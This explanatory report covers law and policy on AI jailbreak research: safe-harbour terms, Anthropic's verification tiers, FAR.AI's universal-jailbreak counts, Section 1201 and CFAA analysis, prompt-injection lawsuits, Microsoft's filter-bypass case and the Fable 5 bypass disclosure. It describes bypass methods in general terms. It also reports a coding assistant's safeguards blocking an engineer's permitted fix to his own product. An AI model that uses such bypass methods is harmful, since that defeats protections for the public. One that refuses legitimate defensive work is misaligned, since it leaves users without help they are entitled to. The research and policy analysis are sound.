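HackerOne (2026) turned much of the legal half into the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a statement that companies can adopt without drafting their own. HackerOne announced it on 20 January as a companion to the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a 2022 statement for conventional security research.

A company that adopts HackerOne's safe harbour statement first agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. HackerOne's guidance lists "safety bypasses" among the things researchers may test, along with unintended outputs and robustness. This makes the statement more useful to jailbreak researchers than a traditional security policy, under which a company might say that a forbidden answer is not a vulnerability.

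The company then agrees not to take legal action over the research and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. Without these exemptions, a tester could have permission under one document to look for harmful answers but breach another by asking for them. HackerOne's announcement does not list a promise to keep accounts open, so the technical half of the 2024 proposal is at best partly met.

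If a third party brings a claim over authorised research, the adopter must support the researcher. This support could be very important to a tester whose work involves a supplier's system, but it does not end the claim. The safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, so an airline whose chatbot runs on another company's model cannot waive that company's terms.

HackerOne also differs from Anthropic on how to judge good faith. Under its guidance, an AI company may not decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to common practice in security research. Relying on common practice works less well for AI than for ordinary software, because researchers have yet to settle on one for jailbreaks. The company also may not withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement, though protection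 never covers research done for extortion.

The three sets of promises compare as follows.

| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Anthropic's code and infrastructure bounty, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Covered | Covered on systems within the programme's scope | Out of scope; separate channel |
| Lawsuits by the company | None over good-faith research | None over good-faith research | None if Anthropic finds good faith |
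| Account bans | None over good-faith research | Limited exemptions from terms; no stated promise on accounts | No promise |
| Who judges good faith | A court, if the dispute gets that far | Both sides, with common practice as a guide | Anthropic |

Adopting the AI safe harbour does not widen a programme's scope. If a company has listed only its website for testing, its chatbot remains off limits. A tester therefore has to check the scope as well as the badge that HackerOne puts on an adopter's page.

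HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the framework, and it is hard to judge how many companies have joined since. Its older Gold Standard statement gives a rough idea of how slowly such promises spread. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that statement on 171 (29%) of the 590 programmes visible to an ordinary researcher's account. Take-up of the AI version may well be lower, because companies have to choose it, whereas HackerOne turns the Gold Standard statement on by default for new programmes. The count deserves some caution, since pwnkit makes an automated testing tool and has not published its data.

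Pwnkit's audit also counted 131 programmes that banned automated tools, 259 that did not mention them and only two that explicitly allowed them. It sorted the policies by keyword search, which can misclassify qualified rules. But if the figures are even roughly right, the bans would be awkward for AI research, because a serious search for jailbreaks may involve many hundreds of attempts, which would be tedious to type by hand.

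HackerOne sells testing services and gains if more companies invite testers, so its claim to have removed legal ambiguity deserves some scepticism. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, was more measured in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, saying that the Justice Department's 2022 policy of not charging good-faith security researchers had helped them but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI. A private framework partly fills the gap until prosecutors provide that guidance.

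### Vetted access

A developer can also select testers instead of inviting everyone. CyberScoop describes OpenAI's red-team network, which outsiders apply to join. OpenAI commissions the work and decides who does it. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Members have clear permission to test, but they work on questions OpenAI has chosen. Researchers who want to study safety or misuse can apply to a separate programme.

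Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is for people whose ordinary security work its safeguards would otherwise block. A safe harbour excuses someone for getting past a safeguard, but this program adjusts the safeguards for approved users so that they have less reason to bypass them. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, so an approved user who jailbreaks the model to get something outside her tier would have no better excuse than anyone else.

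Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
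| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, up to 25 users | None set |

The conditions become stricter with each tier. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and confirms that it has security measures such as multi-factor login. For Red Team Access, it must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use, and provide evidence that it does this kind of work. For a testing firm, this evidence can be an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm without either needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Anthropic and the United States government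 jointly review every application for the highest tier.

These checks make some sense for tools that can help people break into computers, but they reproduce a problem Longpre and colleagues described. Independent researchers can get no tier higher than Defense Access, however skilled they are. Universities can apply as organisations, but they too must show they meet the requirements of the tier they want.

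Approval is also narrow. A security firm accepted for work on its own systems needs separate approval to use the programme for clients, and Anthropic can remove it if it serves them without that approval. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that an applicant made public, Anthropic limited the approval to the uses described in the application and reserved the right to narrow or revoke it. The email predates the three tiers, but Anthropic still claims "sole discretion" to withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

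The programme changes only cybersecurity safeguards, so it would not help the engineer writing a chemical-safety report or a toxicologist whose questions trigger a filter meant to stop weapons developers.

Participants also give up some privacy. Many business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic wants these records from members of the programme so that it can look for misuse, and by default it requires that human reviewers be able to read exchanges its automated systems flag. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic later let them join through a separate workspace that did keep data. Now an organisation can keep zero data retention for internal work if it already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic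 also plans to let eligible organisations hold the records in cloud storage that they control.

### The complaint that criminals need not ask

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a software engineer attacked the whole arrangement. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for security problems in a product he was responsible for. It found one that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it before it finished the repair. The safeguards had also blocked him on other occasions, when he wanted to know whether a published attack would work against his own service.

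He objected to waiting several days, handing over his passport and losing any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He pointed out that criminals use models without safeguards. He finished the job with open-weight models hosted in the European Union, including GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw and helped him repair it.

Anthropic's published explanations address some of these concerns. The company says people don't need the programme for everyday secure development, such as reviewing code or patching known issues. Persona, an identity-checking company, holds the ID images, and Anthropic says it can view them but does not copy or store them. Persona may use the data only to verify identities and improve its fraud prevention. The complaint about data retention is also too broad, because the present rules exempt some organisations.

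But his main point still holds. Checking whether a published attack works on one's own system is ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic itself lists "validating exploits" among the activities that may need approval. Although two days is a reasonable time to process an application, it is a long time to leave a known vulnerability unfixed. A company that expects to need such help would do better to apply before an emergency, but that is little help to someone who first learns of the restriction during one.

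Anthropic's better argument is that it can't tell from a request alone whether the person owns the system under attack. Identity checks and stored records give it some way to distinguish owners from intruders, or at least to find out later whom it helped. These measures burden honest users more than dishonest ones, who may go elsewhere. The value of the checks depends on how good the alternatives are and how easily other companies' safeguards can be bypassed.

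The engineer was angry enough to write the post, but by his account he did not jailbreak Claude. He moved the work to models that would accept it, and so avoided breaking Anthropic's rules.

### What independent testers found in four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, published evidence of how much safeguards differ between models. It tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 under the same conditions. The group collected more than 60 publicly documented types of jailbreak and built software to combine them. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each model, using harmful requests about cybersecurity and about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons.

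An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200, with none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200, with none found |

Expert guidance made a large difference. Random search produced 63 of the jailbreaks on Grok and 18 of those on Gemini, and the experts' combinations produced the rest. The expert attacks were also much more likely to work in three or more fields. But with FAR.AI's software, a person with no particular insight could still have found a working method on either model.

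The costs are more useful for comparing the models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. An attacker without FAR.AI's software would have to build something similar, while one who copied a published method might pay almost nothing. FAR.AI did not measure whether the forbidden answers would have helped anyone do real harm. It also did not show that the two stronger models were secure, because it left out more complex and expensive attacks that adapt to a model's responses. All four results describe particular versions at the time of testing, and developers can fix a weakness once they know about it.

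Even so, the comparison partly supports the engineer's complaint. If one company's safeguards hold and another's fail for under $60, someone with bad intentions can take the request to the weaker model. But the two strong results are evidence against the further conclusion that safeguards are useless, because Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models much harder to misuse, at least against known attacks. FAR.AI attributed such results to several independent layers of protection. The case for asking honest users to identify themselves is stronger when a model's safeguards do stop other people.

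The study also shows why permission from one developer at a time may not be enough. Members of OpenAI's network work on what OpenAI commissions, and Anthropic rewards people for breaking Anthropic's safeguards, so neither arrangement would by itself produce a ranking across rival companies. Anyone who wants to repeat FAR.AI's comparison within the rules needs permission under four sets of terms, and a single refusal could remove the company that most needed examination. FAR.AI gave all the companies its findings before publication and withheld operational details from the public, which is the sort of conduct the 2024 proposal was meant to protect.

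### People who never gave permission

A penetration tester who uses Claude for a client needs at least two permissions. The client has to authorise the attack on its systems, and Anthropic has to allow the use of its model for that work. Neither permission replaces the other. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance.

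Neither a client nor an AI developer can consent to testing on anyone else's behalf. A client's network may contain its customers' records or connect to a supplier that knows nothing about the test. In its bounty policy, Anthropic tells researchers not to compromise other people's accounts or privacy, and to report any data they come across by accident. A tester who switches off a model's safeguards with the developer's full agreement owes outsiders at least the same care, because that agreement covers only what she may do to the developer's own system.

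A researcher who asks a chatbot for forbidden text and deletes the answer hardly involves outsiders, but a model that can run programs and reach the internet may act on a system that nobody meant to include in the test. Scope limits in a contract do not physically stop the model, so the tester also needs technical barriers and someone watching who can end the test. HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research includes avoiding harm to individuals and the public. A tester who skipped those precautions could therefore lose the protection of a safe harbour even though the developer had invited her to test.

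## United States law: the copyright petition of 2024 and Microsoft's suit against sellers of bypassed access

A tester who bypasses a safeguard without the developer's permission usually breaches a contract. In the United States she may also worry about two federal statutes, Section 1201 of copyright law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from Section 1201, and the Copyright Office refused, mainly because it thought the statute didn't apply to their work. Two months later Microsoft sued a group under both statutes, accusing it of selling bypassed access to Microsoft's AI service.

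### How Section 1201 works

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), to protect the digital locks that copyright owners put on films, music and software. The section bans circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Two further bans cover trafficking in tools or services designed mainly to defeat such access controls, and in tools designed mainly to defeat measures that protect the owner's other rights, such as a block on copying.

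To circumvent a measure is to descramble or decrypt a work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person must apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is the standard example.

A ban on breaking digital locks can stop people from using copyrighted works in lawful ways. Congress therefore included some permanent exemptions, such as those for encryption research and security testing, and set up a procedure for temporary ones. Every three years the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, takes petitions and evidence and consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The Register then makes a recommendation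 to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts the final rule. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and by 2024 there were more than two dozen. One lets people "jailbreak" their phones, which means installing software the manufacturer hasn't approved and is unrelated to jailbreaking a chatbot. Another covers good-faith security research.

The test for a new exemption is strict. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that petitioners bear the burden of showing that copyright protects at least some of the works, that the intended use probably doesn't infringe, that Section 1201 prevents that use, and that the harm is real or likely within three years. An exemption also covers only the act of circumvention. The Librarian can't permit anyone to sell circumvention tools, and can't release anyone from a contract or from another statute such as the CFAA. AI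 companies could therefore still have closed researchers' accounts even if the 2024 petition had fully succeeded.

### What the petitioners asked for

Jonathan Weiss asked for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models solely to research bias. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy supported him and asked that the permission also cover research into any harmful or undesirable output, including discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement. Weiss endorsed the wider request. Klyman and other academics, several of whom had written the safe-harbour proposal that March, also filed in support. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research.

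The supporters' best argument was that the existing exemption for security research might protect someone who finds a way to steal data through a chatbot, but might not protect someone who shows that the chatbot discriminates by race, because discrimination isn't obviously a security flaw. They described three obstacles to their work: accounts that a company can revoke, limits on how many requests a user may send, and the safeguards themselves. They added that fear of liability under Section 1201 made the risk of losing an account worse.

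The opponents came mostly from the software and entertainment industries. ACT, an association of app developers, thought the proposal had no clear limits and might damage "all software markets". The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers were adding AI to disc players, so an exemption for AI systems might cover the players as well. Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners, complained that the petitioners had not identified any locks they needed to break. It argued that the real obstacle was AI companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office had no power to change.

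### Why the Register refused

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed with Joint Creators on the central point. She called the research socially important and recommended denying the exemption anyway.

She first narrowed the request to online generative AI services tested without the operator's consent. The petitioners had given no example of Section 1201 obstructing research on models that people run themselves. According to one of their own sources, independent testers concentrated on Meta's open models because nobody could close their accounts. Research that an operator had authorised needed no exemption, because circumvention by definition happens without authority.

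Perlmutter largely agreed with the researchers on the first points of this narrower request. She thought that some programs in an AI service were probably under copyright, though she noted that nobody had settled whether the models themselves were, or whether a person typing into a chatbot ever gains access to a model. She also thought that the research was likely to be fair use.

The petition failed on causation. Companies could shut researchers out because they controlled the services, and they would keep that control without Section 1201. One jailbreak study left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. Nothing indicated that the copyright statute had deterred the researchers. In another case, the image service Midjourney banned Reid Southen, who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two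 more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept his subscription fees, but Perlmutter saw no sign that it had threatened him under Section 1201.

The petitioners also said that the statute had a general chilling effect. Perlmutter accepted that they didn't need to produce a threatening letter to prove this, but they hadn't named a single project that anyone had dropped because of Section 1201. The petitioners mentioned that OpenAI, in its copyright litigation with the New York Times, had accused the newspaper of hacking, but she found the accusation vague and not clearly connected to the statute.

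Her other reason went further. She doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything at all, and she went through their techniques one by one.

| Technique | Why Section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban, or using a colleague's | The person supplies valid credentials, so the login system works as intended, even if its owner would object |
| Spacing out requests, or changing network address, to avoid a usage limit | A limit asks users to refrain from something and needs no key; spacing out requests is closer to compliance |
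| Wording a prompt to get past refusals or filters | The service handles the prompt like any other, and the safeguards require no information or process from the user to gain access |
| Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals | The training is unlikely to be an effective access control, and harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident |

She would have taken a different view of someone who hacked the login system itself. She called passwords and API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software to an online service) a "paradigmatic example" of an access control.

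The reasoning on prompts rests on how AI safeguards differ from a lock, which keeps out everyone who lacks the key. An AI service's safeguards let through an almost infinite variety of prompts and stop some others, with no key involved. Perlmutter also cited a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content when nobody was trying to evade them. If ordinary requests get forbidden answers by accident, it is hard to say that a cleverly worded request circumvents the safeguards. She described one type of attack, which adds seemingly random text to a request, as the closest to traditional circumvention, but she suspected that even this didn't impair the safeguard in the statutory sense.

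NTIA disagreed with the result and supported an exemption for AI trustworthiness research. It was more willing to believe researchers who said that the statute deterred them. It also argued that an exemption would still be useful where a contract banned the same conduct, because breaking a contract may have milder consequences than breaking a federal statute. But NTIA agreed with Perlmutter that almost none of the techniques were circumvention. The one exception it made was for jailbreaks that get a model to reveal a system prompt it was trained not to disclose.

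The system prompt is a better candidate than an ordinary forbidden answer, such as a set of dangerous instructions, which doesn't exist until the model writes it. The prompt is an existing text, possibly under copyright, that somebody has tried to keep hidden. Still, NTIA's theory fits the statute awkwardly, because access controls admit people who supply the right information, and nothing a customer supplies is supposed to make the model reveal its system prompt.

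NTIA suggested that if Perlmutter wouldn't recommend a new exemption, she could interpret the security exemption to include some research on bias, on the theory that a biased output is itself a safety flaw. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and partly because it requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorisation, and the researchers had neither. She had "significant reservations" about authorising people to work on somebody else's servers without permission. High volumes of AI requests cost companies money, which might make them less willing to offer free or cheap services.

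Perlmutter also worried that if the government exempted jailbreaking for research, courts might infer that jailbreaking for any other purpose was illegal, when in her view it probably wasn't. Instead of an exemption, researchers got a detailed official opinion that they hadn't needed one. That opinion is useful to a defendant, but it's less secure than an exemption because it doesn't bind courts and Perlmutter repeatedly tied her findings to a thin record.

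Two later court decisions help clarify what the law on circumvention covers. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York held that OpenAI would not have circumvented anything by ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated programs which pages to leave alone. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) describes this as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. The other decision concerned SearchGuard, Google's barrier against automated copying of its search results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court treated SearchGuard as an access control and let Reddit pursue a claim that SerpApi trafficked in a means of bypassing it. The court dismissed the claim under the other trafficking ban because SearchGuard doesn't restrict what people do with the content once they have it.

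Robots.txt is an imperfect comparison for an AI filter, because robots.txt is only a request and the filter does block some answers. But SearchGuard controls access to content that already exists, while most AI safeguards control what a service will produce for users it has already let in. Perlmutter's reading therefore seems better for ordinary jailbreaks.

The Librarian's rule took effect on 28 October 2024 and lasts three years (Federal Register, 2024). Perlmutter invited the researchers to try again with better evidence, and suggested that Congress might want to act. If the Copyright Office kept to its previous timetable, petitions for the next round were due by the end of August 2026. It is unclear whether any of them concerns AI research.

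### Access without authorisation

Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the CFAA, and a company that suffers enough loss can sue. Most CFAA offences require access to a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Congress defined the second phrase as using permitted access to obtain or alter information in the computer that the person isn't entitled to obtain or alter.

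Courts disagreed for years about whether this made it a federal crime to misuse a system one was allowed to use. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own valid login to look up a number plate in a police database for money. He broke his department's rules, but the Court held by six votes to three that he didn't violate the CFAA, because he was entitled to obtain that kind of information. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or can't enter a given area of a system, and a bad motive doesn't turn permitted access into a violation.

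On a simple application of *Van Buren*, a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot commits no offence. Her account lets her send prompts and receive answers, and she has done that for a purpose the company dislikes. But the Court said in a footnote that it would not decide whether gates must be technical or could also be limits in contracts and policies. A developer could therefore still argue that its terms closed the gate, or that the chatbot's refusal was itself a gate.

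Scholars had already disagreed about what should count as a gate. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that a person should be considered a trespasser only when she gets past authentication, a requirement to prove who she is. Under that test, a jailbreak from her own account would be lawful under the CFAA. A broader test would count any technical restriction, including a filter that doesn't ask for a password. Siva Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert found in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) that the same attack on machine learning might be unlawful in one part of the country and lawful in another. They correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would read the statute narrowly.

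The broader test has the same problem that Perlmutter identified with Section 1201. If a model answers a question when a user phrases it one way and refuses when she phrases it another, she can't easily tell where the gate is, and people ought to be able to tell what a criminal statute forbids. The definition of exceeding authorised access also concerns information "in the computer", which fits a stored system prompt or another customer's records much better than a paragraph the model has just generated. Someone who jailbreaks a model to extract stored secrets therefore faces a greater risk of liability under the CFAA than someone who gets it to write a phishing email.

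The Justice Department reduced the criminal risk further in May 2022. Under its charging policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. They also shouldn't charge people with exceeding authorised access merely for violating a website's terms of service. The policy doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw and then demands money to keep quiet about it. The department can change the policy, defendants can't enforce it, and it doesn't bind companies that sue. Its protection for researchers, like the copyright exemption, is limited to security work and so leaves out some AI research.

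### The OpenEvidence suits

A set of American lawsuits raised the question about prompts. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service that answers doctors' medical questions, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged theft of trade secrets, violations of the CFAA and the DMCA, breach of contract and unfair competition.

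The complaint in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* alleged that the defendants had executed dozens of "prompt injection" attacks to make OpenEvidence's service reveal how it worked. The complaint, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI trade secret case OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical complaint* (2025), describes prompt injection as a type of cyberattack that disguises malicious inputs as legitimate prompts. If a court had accepted that description, it might have treated typing a sentence into a chatbot as hacking.

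OpenEvidence restricted its service to medical users, and it also accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). This makes the case a poor test of jailbreaking, because a court could find that the defendants entered without authorisation by using someone else's identity and never decide whether their prompts were unlawful.

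In June 2025 Pathway asked the court to dismiss the suit. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* (2025) reported that Pathway called the complaint speculative and an attempt to thwart competition. Another competitor, Doximity, then bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October, before the judge ruled on the merits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) explains that OpenEvidence withdrew "without prejudice", meaning it could sue again, and planned to press the same allegations in a suit it had already brought against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled a third case, against Veracity Health, around the same time.

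OpenEvidence sued Doximity in June 2025, alleging that engineers had posed as doctors and manipulated its AI into revealing proprietary code, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. Doximity asked the court to dismiss the case and accused OpenEvidence of using lawsuits to stifle competition. OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports that Judge Richard Stearns let OpenEvidence proceed with claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, and that Doximity can pursue counterclaims including false advertising and defamation.

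The ruling shows that *Van Buren* has not removed the CFAA from disputes about chatbots. A company's computer-fraud claim can survive an early challenge, and defending against one is expensive even for someone who eventually wins. But at that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The alleged facts here include engineers posing as doctors, so the decision doesn't establish that persuading a model to ignore its instructions is, on its own, unauthorised access.

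### Microsoft and Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images through the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. It traced the activity to a group it calls Storm-2139 and sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia that December. The court unsealed the case in January 2025.

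Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants ran a business using keys stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft didn't know exactly how they got all of the keys, but noted that customers sometimes expose keys by leaving them in published code. One program, de3u, gave users a simple screen for requesting images without writing code. Another relayed the requests to Microsoft with the stolen keys attached, so that they looked like requests from legitimate customers. The tools also helped users defeat the content filters and could strip out the data that identified an image as AI-generated. Microsoft said the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

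Security writer Bruce Schneier described the scheme as a paid platform built from bypass tools and compromised accounts. In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (Schneier, 2025), he called the lawsuit positive but was "not sure this will matter in the end". SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft divided the participants into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. Customers also got instructions for producing illicit content.

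In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia, who appeared to live in Iran; Alan Krysiak, in the United Kingdom; Ricky Yuen, in Hong Kong; and Phát Phùng Tấn, in Vietnam. It identified others only by pseudonyms, including a person in Austria. It also dropped its claims, for the time being, against someone in Illinois whom it linked to the relay software, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Microsoft withheld the name of a second American, in Florida, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*.

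The court granted Microsoft a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed the company to seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft said in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that it was naming the main developers to stop their conduct. It is unclear how much further the case has gone. The named defendants all appeared to live abroad, so even a judgment for Microsoft might be difficult to collect. The allegations against them remain Microsoft's own account unless a court has since made findings.

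### What turned on theft and what turned on the bypass

Microsoft alleged violations of the CFAA, Section 1201, trademark law and the federal racketeering statute. It also brought two claims under Virginia law, for trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) and interference with contracts. The CFAA and Section 1201 claims are the most informative about safeguards.

The CFAA claim depends on the stolen keys. Microsoft says that the Azure service isn't open to the public and that customers must authenticate. Anyone who uses another customer's key without permission therefore enters without authorisation on any reading of *Van Buren*, including Kerr's. To sue, Microsoft needed at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and it said the cost of its months-long investigation easily exceeded that.

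The bypass mattered little to this claim. Microsoft sued three unnamed defendants, Does 8, 9 and 10, for getting into the service illegally even though, as far as it could tell, they had made nothing that violated its content rules. A person with a stolen key can break the law by generating a harmless picture. In this suit, Microsoft did not sue any paying customer merely for getting past a filter from her own account.

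In its copyright claim, Microsoft argues that its API keys control access to copyrighted software, and that the defendants circumvented this control with stolen keys and manipulated requests. It separately alleges that they circumvented its content filters by technical means and so reached parts of its software that would otherwise have been closed to them. To support this, it describes the filtering software as a creative work shaped by "nuanced artistic and safety considerations".

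The stolen keys may help Microsoft less with its circumvention claim than with its CFAA claim. Perlmutter observed that most district courts don't consider it circumvention to use valid credentials without permission. In one case she cited, the judge said that the statute required some manipulation of the technical measure, and that an unauthorized person obtaining a username and password was not enough. This may explain why Microsoft stressed that the defendants' software altered the requests, for instance by redirecting images away from the address that the real customer had specified.

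The allegation about filters matters most to researchers because a court could apply it to someone with a legitimate account. It conflicts with Perlmutter's opinion that getting past a filter with a prompt isn't circumvention. Microsoft could reply that she was considering researchers who typed prompts, whereas Storm-2139 built software that tried to stop the service from rewriting users' requests and reported when a filter had rejected one. That difference is real, and a judge might accept it without treating an ordinary jailbreak as illegal. But Microsoft would still have to show that the filters control access to its *software*, when their obvious purpose is to control which pictures the service produces.

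Microsoft lets trusted customers apply for full control over content filtering, including for legitimate work with sensitive material, so the lack of a filter was not unlawful in itself. The defendants had neither approval to turn the filter off nor the right to use the keys.

### What a researcher and a seller risk

A researcher who jailbreaks a hosted model from her own account, under her real name, and keeps the output to herself has fairly little to fear from the CFAA or Section 1201. A CFAA claim would have to treat the model's refusal as a barrier to access, which *Van Buren* makes difficult. A Section 1201 claim would have to treat the refusal as a measure controlling access to a copyrighted work, a theory the Copyright Office has rejected. A prosecutor would also have to explain why the case fell outside the Justice Department's policy. She is much more likely to lose her account,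 unless a safe harbour protects it.

Her position gets worse if she lies to get in. Opening a second account after a ban probably doesn't violate Section 1201, but a company could argue under the CFAA that the ban had withdrawn her authorisation. That would be a stronger claim than one based only on its terms. Pretending to be a doctor, borrowing a customer's key or going after stored secrets would bring her closer to the facts in the OpenEvidence and Microsoft suits. After the Doximity ruling, researchers should be more careful about using false names, even if what Southen achieved with new accounts makes the practice seem minor to some.

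A seller faces additional rules. The CFAA makes it a crime to traffic in passwords and similar means of access with intent to defraud, so someone who resells stolen keys can commit an offence without sending the model a prompt. Under Section 1201, someone who sells a tool for defeating a genuine access control can't rely on any of the temporary exemptions. Courts can award damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, device or offer, so the total grows with the number of customers. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private gain, which describes a seller far better than an unpaid academic. For a first offence, they can reach five years in prison and a $500,000 fine.

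The same analysis leaves a gap for someone who sells jailbreak prompts that buyers use from their own paid accounts. The seller has stolen nothing and handed over no passwords. If a jailbreak prompt doesn't circumvent an access control, selling one isn't trafficking in circumvention. The seller may have broken their own contract with the developer, and could be liable for helping a buyer commit fraud or make illegal images, but neither statute clearly forbids the sale itself. Someone who briefly borrows a friend's key out of curiosity is easier to sue under the CFAA, even though the seller's conduct may be worse.

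## Reporting a bypass: the Claude Fable 5 case of June 2026

Someone who finds a bypass has to decide whom to tell, and neither the CFAA nor Section 1201 gives guidance. The custom in software security is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer first and publishing only after time for a fix. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. Amazon told Anthropic and the White House, and kept its report private. The United States government responded with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users three days after launch.

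### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government several times before the launch and that the government had not objected.

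Amazon was a Glasswing partner and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It is unclear why its researchers were testing Fable 5. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had acted on its own initiative, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model.

The researchers gave Fable 5 software with flaws, some publicly known and others they had planted, and got help that the model had at first refused. This description comes from Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's chief executive, Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Anthropic's first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later said that the model had identified a number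 of vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of who was told about the bypass. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

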